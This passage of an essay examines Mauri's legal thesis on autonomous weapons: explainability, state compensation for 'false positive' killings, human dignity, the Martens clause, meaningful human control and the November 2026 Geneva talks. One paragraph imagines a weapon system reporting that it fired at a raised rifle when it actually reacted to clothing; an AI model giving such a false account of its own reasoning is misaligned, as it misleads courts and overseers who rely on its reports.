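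Mauri does not specify how complete an explanation has to be. If investigators need a full account of the mechanism, the condition effectively bans weapons that depend on large learned systems for as long as nobody can give one. If a readable summary is enough, the condition is easier to meet, but a court would have to know that the summary is true. A system might report that it fired because a man raised a rifle when it had reacted to his clothes. An unreliable explanation could be worse than none, because a judge might rely on it to close the case. For a use this grave, the law should probably require developers to show in advance that the explanations are accurate, which is a higher standard than the thesis sets.

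### How the test changes in war

Human rights law and the law of armed conflict both apply in an armed conflict, and the International Court of Justice has considered twice how they fit together. In its *Nuclear Weapons* opinion (1996), it held that the right not to be killed arbitrarily also applies during hostilities, but that the law of armed conflict, as the more specific law, determines which killings are arbitrary. In its *Wall* opinion (2004), on the barrier Israel was building in occupied Palestinian territory, it held that the protection of human rights does not cease in war. Some matters fall only under the law of armed conflict, some only under human rights law, and some under both.

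Under the first opinion, the strict necessity rule for police no longer determines whether the killing of an enemy soldier was arbitrary. Human Rights Watch accepts this approach and, for war, asks whether autonomous weapons could tell fighters from civilians and weigh civilian harm against military gain. It doubts that they could do either.

Mauri describes three theories of how human rights law and the law of armed conflict relate. Under separation, they are distinct systems, and the law of armed conflict displaces human rights law in its own field. Gerald Draper, a defender of this view, called them "diametrically opposed". Under complementarity, they remain distinct but can fill each other's gaps, and lawyers compare the rules case by case. Mauri thinks the Court moved to this view in the *Wall* opinion. Supporters of harmonisation want to reduce the differences and read the overlapping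 obligations as a single whole.

As Mauri notes, the choice of theory affects the duty to investigate deaths. It should therefore also affect the duty to explain them. Suppose a drone in a combat zone kills a man whom its software has classed as a fighter. If human rights law and the law of armed conflict are separate, the state owes only whatever explanation the law of armed conflict demands. Under complementarity, the law of armed conflict determines whether the man was a lawful target, but the human rights duty to investigate can still apply, so someone must be able to discover why the software classed him as a fighter. Harmonisation would probably have the same result. Even under separation, the state may need an explanation, because the Geneva Conventions oblige states to prosecute war crimes, and prosecutors can do little with a strike that nobody can explain.

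*'Killer Pays'* examines Mauri's other condition, that someone must be responsible for an unlawful killing, as it applies to states in armed conflict. Human Rights Watch expects an "accountability gap", because commanders may be unable to foresee what an autonomous weapon does and American law often protects manufacturers from lawsuits. Mauri thinks the gap is narrower for states, because a state is already responsible if it deliberately uses such a weapon against civilians, or if it tests, plans or supervises carelessly. The remaining gap is the "false positive", an error that nobody could reasonably have prevented and that therefore breaches no rule. Mauri proposes a treaty requiring states to compensate the victims of these errors without proof of fault, modelled on a 1972 convention that makes states pay for damage their space objects cause on the ground. Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts*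 (2016) had already proposed holding states accountable for serious violations of the law of armed conflict involving autonomous weapons. Mauri's scheme would also cover harm where no violation occurred. Mauri admits that the states likely to use these weapons first may refuse to join. The scheme would also depend on explainable machines, because investigators would have to "interrogate" the weapon to find out whether the error was preventable. A state would have good reason to call every error a false positive, since it would then have to pay but would not have broken the law.

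## Human dignity and humanity as objections to machine killing

Suppose an autonomous weapon kills the right person and uses no more force than necessary. On the dignity argument, the killing still wrongs him, because no human being decided on it. The argument makes four claims:

1. Every person has a worth that others must respect, even when they may lawfully kill him.
2. Respecting that worth means that a human being must decide on the killing and understand what it is to end a life.
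3. When an autonomous weapon kills someone, no human being has decided on his death in that way. (The commander who sent the weapon out decided something, but nothing about this man.)
4. International law protects dignity in this sense.

Without the last claim, the killing may be morally wrong but still lawful. Mauri mainly criticizes that claim. Supporters of autonomous weapons usually deny that a human must decide, because they think only the effects of force on people matter.

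### Heyns, Chengeta and Ulgen

Heyns argues that it is "inherently wrong" for a machine to determine that someone should die, even if it would hit the correct target without excessive force. One reason is that the machine reduces a person to "the zeros and the ones of bits". His 2013 UN report repeated the comparison of such weapons to a "mechanized pesticide". His other reason is that the machine takes away the target's hope of being spared. A soldier who has decided to shoot can still relent, but software that has classified someone as a target will fire unless something in the data changes. Heyns compares this to the death penalty and life imprisonment without parole, which in his view violate dignity by "writing off" the person.

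Chengeta starts from constitutional law, where dignity began as a social value and later became a constitutional value and a right. He also draws on ubuntu, an African tradition that ties each person's humanity to that of others. He sees an advantage in the vagueness of dignity because it gives critics of these weapons more arguments.

The international lawyer Ozlem Ulgen relies on Kant's principle that one must never treat people merely as means. As a legal basis, Ulgen cites the "elementary considerations of humanity" that the International Court of Justice invoked in *Corfu Channel* (1949), a case about Albania's failure to warn ships of a minefield in its waters. Mauri objects that someone would still have to show that these considerations are a source of law in their own right and that they cover decisions by machines.

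### Whether machine force is "inhuman" treatment

Mauri dismissed Heyns's claim that force by a machine is "inhuman" by definition, arguing that courts look only at what happens to the victim. The case law is slightly less clear. In *Tyrer v. the United Kingdom* (1978), the authorities on the Isle of Man had a 15-year-old boy birched. He suffered no severe or lasting injury, but the European Court of Human Rights found the punishment degrading because it treated him "as an object in the power of the authorities". The Court also held it against the authorities that total strangers had beaten him, so it can matter who inflicts the harm. But it treated this as one circumstance among several and called the punishment degrading, not inhuman, so the case doesn't support defining all force by machines as inhuman.

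### Mauri's doubts about dignity as law

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights states that all people are born equal in dignity, but does not define the word. Later treaties use it in many contexts, but the European Convention does not mention it. Mauri finds that courts and committees use it mainly in two ways. Sometimes they use it to add weight to an existing right, as when the European Court called racial violence "a particular affront to human dignity". At other times they use it to extend a right. In *Yakye Axa v. Paraguay* (2005), about an indigenous community without adequate food, water or health care, the Inter-American Court held that the right to life includes living conditions compatible with dignity.

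Dignity may add nothing when it only supports another right. In *Bouyid v. Belgium* (2015), where police had slapped two brothers, the European Court of Human Rights held that force diminishes human dignity when the person's own conduct has not made it strictly necessary. Mauri points out that, on this reasoning, the force violates dignity just because it is unnecessary. A judge who applied the same reasoning to a necessary killing by a machine would therefore find no violation.

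A separate right to dignity would avoid this difficulty. Some national constitutions and the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights contain one, but Mauri doubts that human rights law in general recognises it. National courts also understand dignity in very different ways.

Governments have not made the meaning of dignity any clearer. At the Geneva talks in 2014, Germany said that even in war people must not become "simple objects of machine action", and spoke of a right to dignity. Brazil called dignity a principle. France treated it as a matter of ethics, and Denmark listed it among the "almost poetical expressions" in the debate. Mauri concludes that states have no clear idea what dignity legally requires of these weapons.

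He also rejects Heyns's comparison with the death penalty, because an execution is nothing like a police operation in which someone must decide in a split second. This is persuasive for emergencies, since a human officer with half a second to stop a bomber is also unlikely to spare him. It is less persuasive for the drone in the earlier example, which watched the baker for three weeks, because a human crew would have had plenty of time to reconsider.

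### Replies in defence of dignity

Vagueness alone should not defeat the argument, since "arbitrarily" is vague too and courts have given it a meaning case by case. Defenders also don't need a separate right to dignity, because they can ask courts to extend the right to life, as the Inter-American Court did, to cover who decides on a killing as well as whether it was necessary. Mauri accepts that dignity could work this way, and thinks people should use it against autonomous weapons once they have a better account of it.

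Heyns cites a German case that partly helps the defenders too. In 2006, Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state would be treating the passengers as mere objects. Dignity ruled out the killing even though it might have saved many lives. But the court did not extend this reasoning to the hijackers, since the state would be responding to what they had chosen to do. The gunman whom an autonomous weapon correctly identifies is in a similar position to the hijackers. The baker is more like a passenger, but existing law protects him from a mistaken killing.

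Supporters of autonomous weapons such as Kenneth Anderson, Daniel Reisner and Matthew Waxman raise a different objection. They argue that the principle of humanity is about protecting people in war as well as possible, whether a human or a machine does it. If human soldiers would wrongly kill three families in an operation and machines only one, insisting on human decisions would mean two more families die. Defenders of dignity can answer that some ways of killing are wrong even when they reduce the number of deaths, which is a respectable position in ethics and roughly what the German court held. But they should acknowledge that the two additional families who would die also have dignity.

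It is also hard to explain why the argument applies only to autonomous weapons. A gunner who shells a map reference may know nothing about the people there, and an officer who approves a computer's proposal in 20 seconds has hardly considered the person. The British campaign group Article 36 extends the argument to the officer's case. Its *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* calls on states to stop using AI to recommend targets until there are international rules, partly because such systems treat people "en masse as objects to be processed". This position is more consistent, but it goes further than Mauri's 2024 article on the Israeli systems, which does not treat such software as unlawful in itself.

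In the conclusion of the thesis, Mauri offers an argument as a hypothesis for further research. He thinks supporters of autonomous weapons confuse "human" with "humane". They point out that Hitler was human but rarely humane, and infer that a machine could be humane without being human. Mauri replies that the law rests on values as well as rules, and that an algorithm can apply a rule but cannot grasp the value behind it. He argues that when a machine decides to kill a person, there is an "asymmetry in humanity", because nobody on the other side recognises that person as a fellow human being.

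This is hard to reconcile with the spam-filter comparison in Mauri's discussion of police training. If understanding is unnecessary for a lawful use of force, Mauri has to explain why dignity requires it. The best answer is probably that training is meant to prevent wrongful deaths, while dignity concerns what people owe to someone they may rightfully kill. The thesis does not develop this answer.

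### One root for dignity and humanity

Mauri argues that dignity in human rights law and humanity in the law of armed conflict have a common origin, whichever theory one adopts of how the two bodies of law relate. A draft preamble to the 1949 Geneva Conventions named respect for human dignity as the main principle behind them, but states could not agree on a preamble and dropped it. In 2001, the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia wrote that both bodies of law start from "the concern for human dignity". Mauri infers that if states accept that nobody may leave decisions about human life to non-humans, this requirement would follow from both principles.

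The inference is too quick, because the two bodies of law already draw very different rules from their shared concern, above all on when the state may kill. A rule about who decides could still plausibly be the same in both, since it doesn't depend on how much killing the law permits. Such a rule would be useful because it would apply to a drone strike abroad even when states disagree about whether there was an armed conflict.

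### The Martens clause

The Martens clause, a provision of the law of armed conflict, seems to turn moral principles into law. It is named after the Russian delegate who proposed it at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. Where states have made no specific rule, civilians and fighters remain protected under the clause by principles that come from custom, "the laws of humanity" and "the requirements of the public conscience". The clause was a compromise. The great powers wanted to be free to execute civilians who took up arms against an occupier, smaller states wanted to treat them as lawful combatants, and the vague wording allowed both sides to sign. States have repeated the clause in many treaties since, including the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which the Geneva talks take place.

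Many lawyers regard the clause as only an aid to interpretation. Courts have used it to confirm results they could reach without it, or to reject the argument that anything not forbidden by treaty is allowed. Nobody has yet treated a weapon as illegal on the basis of the clause alone, and in the *Nuclear Weapons* proceedings many states denied that it was binding. Other lawyers reply that this reading makes the clause redundant, because custom binds states without it. Antonio Cassese, an Italian international lawyer, proposed a middle way, in which the clause allows a customary rule to form with less state practice than usual, as long as the conviction that the rule is binding is strong enough.

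Mauri prefers Paolo Benvenuti's theory, which describes humanity as the "universal, and at the same time historically determined" foundation of the law of armed conflict. Humanity develops in content with history and has direct legal force only where no other rule covers the case. Applied to autonomous weapons, this means that the law never had to state that a human must decide, because until now only humans could. That requirement becomes apparent once machines can take over the decision.

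In the thesis, Mauri therefore argues that the principle of humanity in the clause could be a sufficient legal basis for a ban, without a new treaty. For this, he says, enough actors, including NGOs and civil society as well as states, would have to accept that making a person the object of a lethal decision by algorithms violates that person's dignity. In 2019 he thought this was "not at the horizon yet". Even the fiercest opponents of the weapons kept asking for a treaty, as if the clause were not enough. Mauri partly blamed the opponents for this, because they had called for a ban for almost five years without explaining clearly why machine killing is wrong.

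Mauri gives no number for "enough" and doesn't settle how much the main military powers' refusal would count. Most international lawyers would also hesitate to give campaign groups a role in making law that binds states.

One year after the thesis, Mauri (2020) returned to the clause in *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. He had been a delegate of the Holy See but does not accept its whole case. Its representatives had argued that decisions over life and death call for compassion, which nobody can program. Mauri replies that the law does not oblige human soldiers to spare a lawful target, so the point has "at best a moral relevance". One could answer that the Holy See wants the law to keep mercy possible, not to require it.

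Mauri takes a somewhat firmer position on the clause in the article than in the thesis. In the thesis chapter on war, he leaves open whether the clause is a source of law or only an ideal, although in the general conclusion he sides with those who give such principles legal force. In the article, he writes that one should accept that the clause also has "normative effects", meaning that it can bind states. But the clause does not forbid a particular weapon until its content is clear, and he still finds that states often cite it as a reason for new law.

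Mauri also gives an example that should worry anyone who relies on moral repugnance. In 1139, a Church council banned the use of crossbows against Christians. Mauri explains that a peasant with little training could shoot down a knight, which a chivalric society found intolerable. The public conscience of the time apparently protected a class of warriors. If the content of humanity depends on history, lawyers need a way to tell moral insight from this kind of self-interest, which is another reason to ask for the argument behind the repugnance.

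### Meaningful human control

Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013, and it soon became popular in Geneva, largely because each government could interpret it in its own way. Mauri distinguishes a narrow reading from a broad one.

On the narrow reading, a person must deliberate on each attack, and merely pressing a button is not enough. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey requires that the commander know the full context of the attack, notice unexpected changes, have time to consider the significance of the target and be able to call off the attack. On the broad reading, people can exercise control earlier, by designing and testing a system so that it behaves predictably. The US Department of Defense asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not clearly require a decision about each target. Russia told the Geneva talks that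 it did not doubt the need for human control, but it opposed any legal document on these weapons.

Most people who support the narrow reading want to ensure that someone is responsible when things go wrong. Mauri considers this their weakest argument, because states can assign responsibility in other ways, such as through a duty to compensate victims. The narrow reading is necessary only if human deliberation matters in itself, even when the killing is otherwise lawful.

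Mauri finds no requirement of meaningful human control in treaties or customary law. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights wrote in 2015 that machine autonomy in selecting human targets should be subject to such control, apparently the first statement of this kind in a commentary on a human rights treaty. The European Parliament used the term "meaningful human control" in a 2018 resolution. Neither text is binding or defines the term.

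Mauri thinks meaningful human control would fit best among the general principles of international law, such as good faith or the equality of states, which can bind states without the uniform practice that custom needs. But states have to recognise a general principle, and they cannot recognise this one while they hold opposite views of what it means. For now, he classifies it as a "programmatic" principle, one that should guide new law but does not bind anyone.

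This verdict seems right, and it also means that meaningful human control cannot rescue the dignity argument. The narrow reading relies on dignity to explain why a human must decide, so if dignity lacks settled legal force, the demand for control does too.

### The Geneva agreement of November 2026

The moral view has gained support since the thesis. The UN Secretary-General has called the targeting of people by machines "a moral line that must not be crossed", according to *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. The Catholic position remains firm. *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare*, a summary by the US bishops' conference of the encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*, states that nobody may delegate lethal force to automated processes. Yet the Red Cross, like the campaigners Mauri described in 2019, does not rely on existing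 principles alone. In its October 2025 position paper, it still considers new binding rules urgently necessary.

In the Geneva compromise of 21 November 2026, governments undertook only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed to start negotiating rules that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability.

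The outcome is a poor measure of how many states accept the dignity argument. The Convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so a single government can stop an agreement. ABC News cites activists who say that most countries supported work towards a treaty, but those countries may want one for reasons other than dignity, such as doubts about reliability or fear of an arms race. On Mauri's theory, their support could help establish a legal principle only if they say that machine killing violates human dignity. Most lawyers would draw the opposite conclusion, because a state that asks for a new prohibition seems to concede that the law does not yet contain one.
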